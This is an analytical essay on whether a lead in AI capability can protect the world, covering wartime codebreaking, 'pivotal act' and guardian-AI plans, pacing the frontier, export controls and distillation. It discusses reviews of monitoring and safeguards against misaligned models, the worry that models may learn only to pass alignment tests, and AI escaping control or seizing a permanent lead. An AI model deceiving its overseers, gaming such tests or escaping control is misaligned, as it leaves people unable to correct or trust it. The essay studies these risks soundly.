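Secrecy also slows allies. French intelligence had given Poland stolen documents that helped it break Enigma, but the Poles didn't tell France they had succeeded until about five weeks before the German invasion. Britain later treated the United States similarly. The US Navy's *History of The Bombe Project* (1944) complains that the Navy was left "in the position of not getting anything unless we asked for it". The American programme might have started earlier if Britain had been more open, although Britain had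 good reason to fear leaks.

A leader also can't be sure it is still ahead. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German submarines, suspected that the Allies were reading Enigma. The high command replied that this was impossible and blamed aircraft, radio direction-finding or a traitor. Meanwhile, German codebreakers were reading the cipher the Allies used to direct their convoys. For months in 1943 the Allies used decrypted Enigma messages to move ships away from submarines, and the Germans read the new orders and moved the submarines after them.

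Symantec's *Buckeye* shows that an espionage group, which Axios links to China, was using versions of NSA tools by March 2016. This was before the Shadow Brokers appeared and at least a year before they published the tools. It is not publicly known how the group got them. Symantec thinks the group may have rebuilt them after recording an NSA attack, in which case the agency exposed its tools by using them. Symantec published these findings in 2019, three years after the group's first known use of the tools.

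A rough calculation shows how uncertain a leader's position can be. Suppose an agency keeps 50 flaws secret, and each has a 6% chance every year that somebody else will find it. After $n$ years, the share that others have found is on average

$$1 - (1 - 0.06)^n$$

After five years this comes to 27%, or about 13 of the 50. The agency wouldn't know which 13, so it would have to choose between giving up the whole collection and leaving its own country exposed to some of it.

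A leak can also turn the leader's capability against the people it was supposed to protect, and the damage is greater when the lead is bigger. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak of NSA tools to the theft of some of the American military's Tomahawk missiles, according to Fortune (2017). The leak was worse than a missile theft in one respect, because anyone could copy and reuse the tools, as they could a stolen AI model.

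Most of that damage never appears in the leader's accounts. FedEx reported a $300 million loss from an attack on a European subsidiary, more than the NSA was spending each year on its encryption programme.

### Leads that may still be secret

These cases may be misleading, because outsiders hear about a secret lead only after someone exposes, rediscovers or declassifies it. The public learned about the wartime work on Enigma in the 1970s. Someone listing the known leads in 1990 would have missed GCHQ's discovery and the CIA's ownership of Crypto AG. Buchanan accepts that the NSA may have found new methods to replace those it was losing, and that outsiders can't tell whether it did without another leak. An intelligence agency could also have known for years about some of the weaknesses that two AI companies disclosed in December 2026.

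The known cases probably make secret leads look shorter than they are, since the longest are the most likely to be still running. But agencies also hide their failures and tend to describe their successes generously. A CIA history, for example, called Crypto AG "the intelligence coup of the century". We therefore can't use the known cases to estimate how long a typical lead lasts. They are more reliable evidence of the drawbacks of secrecy, because an agency with an undiscovered lead still has to hide it and can't be sure that nobody else has the same capability.

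### Listening and protecting

Eavesdropping can succeed while missing a great deal. The Crypto AG operation was enormously valuable even though the Soviet Union and China, America's main adversaries, never bought the company's machines. But a defence that did not work against the two strongest opponents would be a failure. Similarly, reading submarine messages a day and a half late was much better than not reading them at all, but some convoys were attacked during the delay.

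A lead in spying can even weaken a country's own defences. While the NSA was using EternalBlue, American military computers running Windows had the flaw it exploited. An employee told reporters that if others had obtained the tool, the whole Department of Defense would have been vulnerable.

DES is the clearest case of a secret lead that protected people. The designers used what they knew to strengthen the cipher, so banks and companies were protected without knowing the secret or paying to keep it. When Murphy published the method in 1990, the designers lost their lead, but the protection was already built into every DES machine.

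## Plans that rely on a protective AI

The designers of DES needed their lead only until they had finished the cipher. Some plans for a protective AI would also use a lead once, to end a danger, while others need one for as long as the danger lasts. The cost depends heavily on how long the lead must last. A project can overspend for a year or two in an emergency, but one that must always keep its AI ahead has to keep up with the growth of every rival's budget.

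### A single decisive act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects an AI far more capable than humans to kill everyone unless its makers have first solved very hard technical problems. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that a project that built such a system safely would have to use it for a "pivotal act", a single large task that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. The usual example is destroying all the world's graphics processors, the chips that train AI models. Yudkowsky doesn't recommend this act, but uses it to show how drastic a sufficient one would be. He also argues that any AI capable of a pivotal act would be capable enough to be dangerous.

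This plan needs only a short lead. Yudkowsky guessed that five other groups would be able to destroy the world two years after the leader could, and that ever weaker groups would follow as the necessary computing power fell. The careful project has to act before those groups catch up, and it has to succeed on the first attempt with a system that nobody has used for anything comparable. Yudkowsky thought this was very unlikely to go well, and in 2023 he called for a worldwide ban on the largest training runs.

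In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that the plan does harm even if nobody carries it out, because a company that intends to shut down everyone else's AI by force gives other companies and governments good reason to fear it. Its own staff may also find it hard to trust colleagues who are preparing to take that much power. Critch agrees that the world needs some way to prevent dangerous AI, but says that one project need not do it alone, since governments and other organisations could achieve the same outcome together.

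Much of this disagreement is about time. If only a few months separate the leader from the next group, an international agreement may come too late. But if rivals learn that the leader plans to act alone, they will probably hurry, which would shorten the lead.

### A guardian for the whole world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world with one decision-making agency at the top. According to *What is a Singleton?* (2006), the agency could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, as long as it can prevent any threat to its supremacy. A singleton has a permanent lead by definition.

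In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers how one AI project might reach that position. If its system went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, a rival's system probably wouldn't go through the same change at the same time, so even a lead of a few months could be decisive. If the change took years or decades, several projects would probably go through it together and none would dominate.

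The AI researcher Ben Goertzel described a guardian in more detail in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012). It would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, have access to worldwide surveillance, and control a large force of robots. It would prevent people from developing technologies that threatened its work, and help end disease and scarcity. Its makers would build in strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its intelligence, or doing anything that most people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

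Goertzel's proposed AI nanny couldn't stay ahead by improving faster than its rivals, because its makers would have forbidden it to improve quickly. It would instead have to slow everyone else's progress for two centuries.

### Coalitions and networks

Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to have a two-year lead over China. They might use six months of it to check their systems at the most dangerous stage, when AI is rapidly improving AI, or give a large share of their computers to safety research. He doubts that a treaty could hold in a close race, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by breaking it. He therefore thinks a deal with rivals has to wait until the democracies are certain to win, when the rivals would gain nothing by refusing.

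Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something similar in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, slow its adversaries' access to chips and use AI to achieve military superiority. It would offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported it, in order to gain members and isolate its opponents. Amodei wanted the coalition to have a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one", but hoped it could make that advantage last. In a January 2026 essay, according to Semafor's summary, he urged democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

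Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, would rather divide the lead among several holders. His paper *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) proposes a network of secure, publicly funded laboratories in different countries, under shared oversight, to work on defences against AI systems that have escaped human control. If one laboratory made a disastrous mistake or fell into the wrong hands, the others could respond. The laboratories would have to continue this work for as long as anyone could build a dangerous system. They would also have to stay close to one another in capability, because the others could not restrain a laboratory that was far ahead of them.

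In *Racing Through a Minefield* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives this task to cautious AI developers in general. He suggests that they deploy their systems urgently once they are confident the systems are safe. The systems could find and repair security flaws, watch for dangerous AI projects and help with further safety research. Dangerous systems built later by careless developers would then have fewer opportunities to do harm. No single developer has to dominate, but the cautious ones together have to stay strong enough to contain whatever the others build.

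The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that helpful AI systems could defend against dangerous ones within ordinary limits. *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) lists several disadvantages for the defender. A dangerous system can break laws, deceive people and cause any amount of collateral damage. A well-behaved one has to respect property and privacy, and its owners may not trust it with the access a strong defence would need. Even a guardian with the better model could lose under those constraints. Byrnes's argument concerns premise two, that being first gives protection. Most measures that would strengthen the defender would also make a guardian more frightening to live under.

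### Which plans need a lead once

| Plan | Who leads | What the lead is for | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | One careful project | A single act that stops dangerous AI | Until the act, perhaps months |
| Aschenbrenner | The US and its allies | Time for safety, then a deal | About two years, then enforcement |
| Amodei | A coalition of democracies | Military superiority and a growing alliance | Temporary at first, perhaps durable |
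| Karnofsky | Cautious developers together | Spreading safe systems and defences | Until dangerous AI is contained |
| Bengio | A network of public laboratories | Countering AI that escapes control | As long as anyone could build it |
| Goertzel | A global AI | Preventing dangerous technology | Up to 200 years |
| Bostrom's singleton | One world authority | Preventing any challenge | Indefinitely |

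Several plans that seem to need only a short lead would need a longer one, because their results would not last without it. If an AI destroyed the world's graphics processors and then switched itself off, the factories and engineers would still exist, and manufacturers could replace the chips within a few years. To prevent that, the AI would have to remain as a permanent guardian and destroy the new chips. Aschenbrenner's deal would also need someone strong enough to enforce it.

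### Time for safety comes out of the lead

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. The sequel proposed an American law to do this. After training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait before using it to improve later models. The wait would be "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a qualified agency could extend it. The company could still use its older models for research, and the proposed rule wouldn't stop it from selling the new one.

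Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version, of 14 days, as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from competitors and investors. Anthropic also delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial", given that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart"; six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

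Suppose a leader is 120 days ahead, about the average lag of open models in 2026, and it alone observes a waiting period after each new model. If research stopped completely during the wait, each day of waiting would shorten the lead by a day. Since researchers can keep using older models, the loss is smaller, perhaps half a day. The table shows how many new models the leader could train before losing its lead.

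| Waiting period | If every day is lost | If half the days are lost |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Gone by the 9th model | Gone by the 18th |
| 60 days | Gone by the 2nd | Gone by the 4th |
| 90 days | Gone by the 2nd | Gone by the 3rd |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how much a waiting period would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). In that model, a 60-day wait after each new system delays ASI by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The delays are short because the best system already in use is only slightly behind the new one, so research continues almost as fast.

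A 126-day wait would provide only about a third of a year, whereas Amodei had written that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. The wait would also be slightly longer than the four-month lead, so a company that waited alone would lose its whole lead to a rival that didn't wait.

One good reason to make the 90-day wait a law is that the gaps between American companies would stay about the same if they all had to wait. Developers elsewhere would still gain up to three months for each new model if they made all their progress independently. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's answer that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees. But open models are 4 to 7 months behind in hacking, so losing 90 days even once would use up between two-fifths and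 three-quarters of that gap. The loss would be smaller if Chinese developers depend on American models, because slower American progress would then slow them too.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks it is a mistake to worry about the lead. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if six more generations of models lead to a system beyond human control, a 14-day delay for each would postpone disaster by only 84 days. In his view, a company that might destroy the world should stop whether or not its competitors do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

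Safety work can also protect the lead. Anthropic used the six-week delay mainly to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues what its developers intend. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic's staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. The delay was worthwhile if one of those flaws would have let a rival steal the model and erase the lead.

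### The leader speeds up the field

Anthropic's strategy is a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that safe practices are compatible with success and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. This works best for the leading company, but Amodei acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A guardian that has to stay ahead therefore makes its rivals stronger sooner, and needs more compute to maintain a lead of the same number of months.

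A company may be able to have a good influence without holding the lead. Mowshowitz argues that a company in second place could also set an example, and Amodei accepts in a footnote that this would work to some extent. Anthropic has at times put the case for leading more strongly. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, which includes the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei has since said the company could have handled that matter better.

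### Who can check the guardian?

If a defender's AI were dangerous or disloyal, a larger capability lead would leave the defender worse off. The best public test of how well anyone can rule this out comes from Anthropic's regular assessments of its own models. The August *Risk Report* (2026) argues in eight main claims that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low.

According to the report, the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and severe misalignment present in every situation is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If a model is misaligned only in some situations, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent the worst harm. The company is less confident about safeguards against a model that is misaligned in every situation, and calls them only "somewhat likely" to work. It also had Claude review the assessment.

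In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

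The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, without the wider access that Anthropic has since promised evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and METR didn't change any conclusions.

METR's main reassurance, that a model's limited ability keeps it safe, wouldn't apply to a protective AI. A system that could defend a country against every hostile AI, or stop other governments from building one, would have to be extremely capable. People would then have to rely on alignment and monitoring, which METR found less convincing. A developer could use the most capable model only in a narrow role, but a protective AI with little access to other systems wouldn't protect much.

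The margin may already be shrinking. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second assessment made with much more access, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains that better access doesn't solve the problem because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model trustworthy or just taught it to pass them. Secrecy makes this harder. Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence on automated research, so the public had to take METR's conclusions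 largely on trust.

A permanent guardian also has to stay trustworthy for much longer than a temporary one. If its system or the people who control it have a constant yearly chance $p$ of going badly wrong, the chance that this happens within $n$ years is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Yearly chance of failure | Within 2 years | Within 20 years | Within 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
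| 1% | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 5% | 10% | 64% | Over 99.9% |

A 1% chance of failure each year might be acceptable in a two-year emergency, but it would make failure very likely over the life of Goertzel's AI nanny. The yearly chance could fall if operators learned from experience, or if a guardian that began well stayed reliable because its design resisted change. But if a guardian replaced its own model every few months to stay ahead, its operators would have to check each new version, probably in less time as the field sped up.

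### Rivals may attack first

A leader can also lose its position to sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a bid for dominance in AI threatens other states whether it succeeds or fails. If the leader loses control of its system, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may gain a "strategic monopoly" in which even nuclear weapons no longer deter it. Rival states therefore have good reason to stop the project early, by secretly disrupting its training runs or, at the extreme, bombing its data centres.

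This thinking has precedents. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. To make the threat of sabotage a stable deterrent, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them.

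Sabotage makes spending a less reliable way to keep a lead. An attack that set the leader back by four months would erase a four-month lead, and the saboteur wouldn't have to match the leader's research spending. The leader would also have to pay to guard its data centres, power supplies and staff.

The threat might fail. Rivals may not notice a decisive advance in software, or may notice too late, and a state that overestimated its rival's progress could start a needless war. But rivals don't have to be sure of success to try. This makes Aschenbrenner's final step, the deal with China, risky. Aschenbrenner hopes that an early offer would prevent a last attempt at sabotage, but Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival has the most reason to attack as certain defeat approaches.

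The more complete the protection a plan offers, the stronger the reason rivals have to interfere. A country a few months ahead in finding and repairing software flaws would threaten its rivals much less than one about to make their nuclear weapons useless. Bengio's network might also reduce the fear if the countries most likely to attack it had their own laboratories in it.

### Promises, elections and shareholders

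The institutions behind a guardian can change even if its AI doesn't. Calvin notes, in a list in Mowshowitz, that Anthropic's current safety policy dropped the company's earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The company also first sold shares to the public in November 2026, so its managers now answer to many more investors. These changes don't prove that Anthropic has become less careful, and it delayed its next model in the same month. But a plan that relies on one company for decades has to work under managers, owners and policies that nobody can predict.

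Governments are no steadier. American presidents serve at most about eight years, so a protective AI that lasted 50 years would answer to at least six or seven of them. Legislatures also lose interest in paying for protection when nothing has gone wrong for a while. The Manhattan Project, which Hendrycks and colleagues say took 0.4% of American GDP, needed political support only until the end of the Second World War.

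### A lead that nobody can challenge

A permanent lead also concentrates power. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state with a strategic monopoly could use AI surveillance to build an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Aschenbrenner fears the same from China. A dictatorship that controlled obedient machines could last indefinitely, because they might not refuse orders or overthrow a ruler as soldiers and police can.

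Aschenbrenner prefers democracies because they can correct their errors. That is a good reason to keep the technology from a dictator, but it also counts against any leader strong enough to ignore correction. A coalition of democracies with overwhelming AI would rely on its own laws and elections to restrain it, because no outside power could. If those failed once, it might be impossible for anyone to restore them.

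The problem arises sooner with private companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei was proposing rules for a race that his own company was winning. Karpf concludes that people should stop entrusting one executive with so much power. Amodei's proposal partly does this, since it includes outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and an agency with power over the waiting period.

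Designers can limit a guardian's power, but each limit makes it less effective. Bengio's laboratories could check one another, though they would have to share more secrets. Goertzel's nanny is supposed to avoid acts that most people would oppose, which leaves minorities unprotected and requires the nanny to judge public opinion honestly. A guardian that the public can switch off is safer to live under, but an attacker could try to have it switched off.

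### Could a guardian pay for itself?

Supporters of a permanent guardian AI can reply that its cost matters less if it pays for itself. Frontier companies already fund much of their progress through sales, and a far more capable system might earn far more. Karpf cites a report that Anthropic expected to tell investors its potential revenue exceeded $30 trillion.

Even that might not pay for a fixed lead for very long. In the earlier example, a leader one year ahead spends $12 billion on its model in year 0, and the bill grows 3.5-fold a year, reaching $22 trillion in year 6 and $77 trillion in year 7. The rival would be spending over $6 trillion in year 6, so both sides would probably have had to slow down before then. Once they did, their spending could grow only as fast as their economies, and a richer leader might hold its position for a long time. The reply is therefore stronger if the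 present boom is temporary.

If a protective AI earned its own money, the public would lose one means of controlling it, because legislators couldn't restrain it by cutting its budget.

Another hope is that a protective AI could improve itself faster than others could improve their AIs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. It also says that no AI can yet design and build its successor alone, and that an AI able to do so might increase the risk of humans losing control.

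Amodei wants speed limits to prevent this kind of full self-improvement. In Gould and Bostock's quotation, the waiting period is "a control rod" for the automation loop. A guardian under these limits would have to give up the method most likely to keep it ahead. Without them, it might keep its lead, but its operators would have little time to find out what each new version was like.

### Holding rivals back

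A guardian could stop others from improving instead of improving faster than they do. Its spending on compute could then stop rising, and its main cost would be policing the others.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom estimates what the most extreme version might cost. The paper imagines a technology so destructive and so easy to make that only constant surveillance of everyone could prevent a catastrophe. If monitoring one person cost about $140 a year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of its economic output. That is much less than a runaway competition in compute would cost. Bostrom doesn't treat money as the main objection, and discusses at length how a tyrant could use such a system.

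Toner's objection to denial applies here too, because the guardian would have to police more strictly every year unless it also stopped progress in chips and methods. If costs keep falling 3.6-fold a year, the rate used earlier, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $2,700 in ten years. The trend may well not last that long, but even five years of it would cut the cost to about $1.7 million, which many ordinary businesses could pay.

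### The American nuclear monopoly

The best reply may be that a guardian needs its lead only briefly, to set up something that lasts without it. As a precedent, Aschenbrenner cites the United States' offer to help other countries with peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up nuclear weapons.

The order of events makes this precedent less encouraging. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere and the United States would eventually give up its bombs. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it would have had to accept inspections while the Americans still had their weapons, and the four-year monopoly ended without an agreement.

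The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, when five countries had tested nuclear weapons. By then the two strongest powers were both vulnerable and wanted to stop the bomb spreading further. The treaty has lasted for more than half a century without either power needing a monopoly, though it hasn't prevented every later attempt to build a bomb.

AI might turn out differently, because a two-year lead in superintelligence could be a greater advantage than the handful of atomic bombs the United States had in 1946. But such a lead could take 144 times the rival's effective compute, which would make it much harder to obtain than the leads of 2026. A developer with a four-month lead would have to negotiate an agreement, or finish some other lasting protection, in less than a tenth of the time the Americans had.

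## Using a temporary lead to need one less

Protection can last without a treaty or a guardian. A hospital that patches a software flaw stays protected against it, whoever has the best model next year. A defender can therefore use a lead of a few months to do this kind of work, and try to depend on the lead a little less with each new model.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls this time an adaptation buffer. While it lasts, people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, but the attackers can't do it yet. The move to post-quantum encryption is an example, since it began long before anyone had a quantum computer big enough to break existing encryption.

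Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay when a capability becomes widely available. Leading companies already do this to some extent by keeping their newest models private, and Toner supports limited delays of this kind. The other is to learn sooner which capabilities are coming. AI companies have begun to run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. OpenAI reported that its Deep Research system was "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already started.

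An early warning can be much cheaper than a longer lead. Suppose attackers are six months behind, and a forecast comes three months before the first model with the dangerous capability. Defenders then have nine months to prepare instead of six. At the 12-fold growth rate used earlier, the leader would need 86% more effective compute to gain the same three months by outspending the follower, and would have to maintain the higher ratio. Trials cost far less, although forecasts can be wrong and officials may not act on them.

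### Why controls wear out

Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, explains in economic terms why denial gets harder over time, as Toner also argues. Each actor compares what a capability is worth to it with what it costs to acquire. As the cost falls, more actors want to acquire it, but the authorities will let only some of them have it. Stopping the rest may eventually take more work than the authorities can sustain, so controls can weaken even if nobody changes the policy.

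The number of actors able to train a given model can grow quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that two years after GPT-3's release, a company offered to match its performance for a tenth of the original cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3.

A small model shows how the burden grows. Let $C$ be the cost of the capability, $n(C)$ the number of actors who would pay that much, and $m$ the number the authorities trust with it. If stopping $x$ actors costs $E(x)$ a year and the authorities can spend $B$, control fails when

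$$E\big(n(C) - m\big) > B$$

The numbers in the table are invented and don't come from Sytsma. At first the capability costs $1 billion, and only ten actors, all trusted, are willing to pay for it. Each year the cost falls to a quarter of what it was the year before, and the number of willing actors doubles. The authorities can spend $1 billion a year. In one version they pay $10 million for each actor they have to stop. In the other, stopping four times as many actors only doubles the bill, which might be possible if they could watch a few suppliers instead of every buyer.

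| Year | Cost of capability | Actors to stop | Bill at $10m each | Bill with cheaper methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $250m | 10 | $100m | $100m |
| 2 | $63m | 30 | $300m | $173m |
| 3 | $16m | 70 | $700m | $265m |
| 4 | $3.9m | 150 | $1.5bn | $387m |
| 5 | $1m | 310 | $3.1bn | $557m |
| 6 | $244,000 | 630 | $6.3bn | $794m |
| 7 | $61,000 | 1,270 | $12.7bn | $1.1bn |

Control fails in year 4 with the first method and in year 7 with the second. An export control that made the capability four times as expensive would delay failure by one year. Delaying it by a second year would take another fourfold increase in cost.

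Sytsma similarly concludes that export controls and rules on cloud computing gain a limited amount of time, and that the authorities can extend it by choosing enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly. In Sytsma's framework, control fails only if three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. In the invented example, control would likewise survive if the capability stopped getting cheaper, if lower prices attracted few new actors, or if the cost of stopping them stayed within the budget.

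The constant price of $10 million per actor is probably too favourable to the authorities, because small projects are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of enforcing international AI agreements, identifies detecting hidden compute as the task most likely to fail when the permitted amount falls. As chips improve, the same amount of compute fits into a smaller building and eventually into consumer hardware.

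### What export controls have delayed

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. The article attributes this partly to computing power, citing an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis in which the United States had 74% of the world's high-end AI capacity and China had 14%. For that ratio, the lead formula gives a lead of about eight months at 12-fold growth. But the United States would have had more chips than China even without controls, so the controls can't account for all seven months.

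Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, argue that the controls failed, because the gap narrowed during three years of tighter restrictions. They think the chip shortage may have helped Chinese companies by pushing them to build cheaper models and give them away. On OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, Chinese open models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Those figures measure popularity, which depends on price and on whether people can run a model themselves, as well as on capability.

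A shrinking gap doesn't prove that the controls had no effect, since it might have shrunk faster without them. Chinese companies also found ways around them. Just Security describes companies stockpiling and smuggling chips, renting computers in other countries and physically carrying training data to Southeast Asia. American officials believe that DeepSeek trained one model on smuggled Nvidia chips of the fastest type. In January 2026 the United States relaxed its rules on some advanced chips. China then discouraged its companies from buying one of them, because it wanted them to use Chinese chips.

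Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI. The most direct evidence of a delay comes from the recent reports about Z.ai's late flagship and Moonshot's release cycle. This evidence is thin, but it suggests a delay of months.

A lead of months could still be useful. Toner thinks chip controls can't stop someone with eight processors in a basement but could more realistically limit who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands. Most of the leading open models come from Chinese companies that need such clusters, so slowing those companies also delays the release of models that anyone can download. Once a model with a given capability is released, the controls no longer help with that capability.

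Controls on the models themselves can hinder defenders. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government later reversed the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 the day after the order as a response to it. The order may have influenced the marketing, but Z.ai must have started training the model before the order was issued.

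CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues that both sides of the debate are wrong. One side assumes that American technology will always be better and ignores the harm of excessive controls. The other wants to sell that technology everywhere so that the whole world builds on American products. A defender who needs only a little time may just have to work out how many months a control adds and what people can finish in those months.

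### What action against distillation has delayed

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil its models, collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax collected more than 13 million of them. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a think tank paper, cites an estimate that the three companies' exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the pieces of text a model processes. DeepSeek's R1 model learned from about 6.4 billion tokens of worked solutions at the corresponding stage of its training. A third of the Claude data would be 8 to 21 times as much, though the companies' actual shares were unequal.

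Nobody knows how many months the copying saved. To measure its effect, researchers would have to train the same Chinese model with and without the copied answers, which CNAS says would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores can't show the effect either, because Chinese models come closest to American ones in areas such as coding, which may be easy to copy but is also what customers pay for. CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market wouldn't put this much effort into distillation if it didn't work, which is a good reason to believe it helps but doesn't show how much.

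Distillation is hard to block. When Anthropic banned fraudulent accounts, others replaced them within hours. When it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day. Cloud companies also sell access to American models and promise their customers privacy, so a developer may see only part of a campaign.

Just Security calls on the government to penalize those who do distillation, starting with trade restrictions and escalating to full financial sanctions if necessary. It acknowledges that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. The Atlantic Council compares the problem to spyware, whose sellers moved elsewhere when one country tightened its rules.

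The only public sign that safeguards have delayed anyone is an anonymous report that they contributed to Z.ai's late release. Safeguards may still be worth having, because research cited by Just Security suggests that a model copied by distillation can keep much of the original's ability while losing some of its restraints. If the copier then publishes the weights, attackers get the capability sooner and with fewer obstacles.

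Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) describes Moonshot's Kimi K3, which combined sophisticated coding ability with low cost, open weights and few guardrails. Once anyone can download a model like that, defenders have to rely on the protections they have already built.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to decide what to build. They divide the path to disaster into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Controls on AI act on the first two stages, while adaptation acts on the last three, on the assumption that the capability will spread.

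| Type of measure | Purpose | Examples for an attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Make dangerous use harder or more costly | Better detection of intruders, international justice agreements |
| Defend | Stop the use from causing harm | AI-assisted cyberdefence, shared information about threats |
| Remedy | Limit the damage afterwards | Spare capacity, rapid repair plans, compensation |

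They offer these as illustrations and don't claim that any particular measure would work. Their precedent for adaptation in general is British roads, where speed limits and safety campaigns helped reduce pedestrian deaths.

The effects of the three types of measure multiply, because expected damage is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from a success. If society halved all three, expected damage would fall to an eighth. But if cheaper AI then doubled the number of attempts every year, damage would return to its old level after three years. A one-off improvement of this kind therefore gives only temporary protection. Protection lasts longer when an attack stops working however many people try it, or when people can cope even if it succeeds.

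The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems because nobody can foresee all the ways failures will interact. Jackson expects the same of economies full of AI agents, which is a reason to spend heavily on coping with failures. Companies and local governments can prepare for them without a frontier model.

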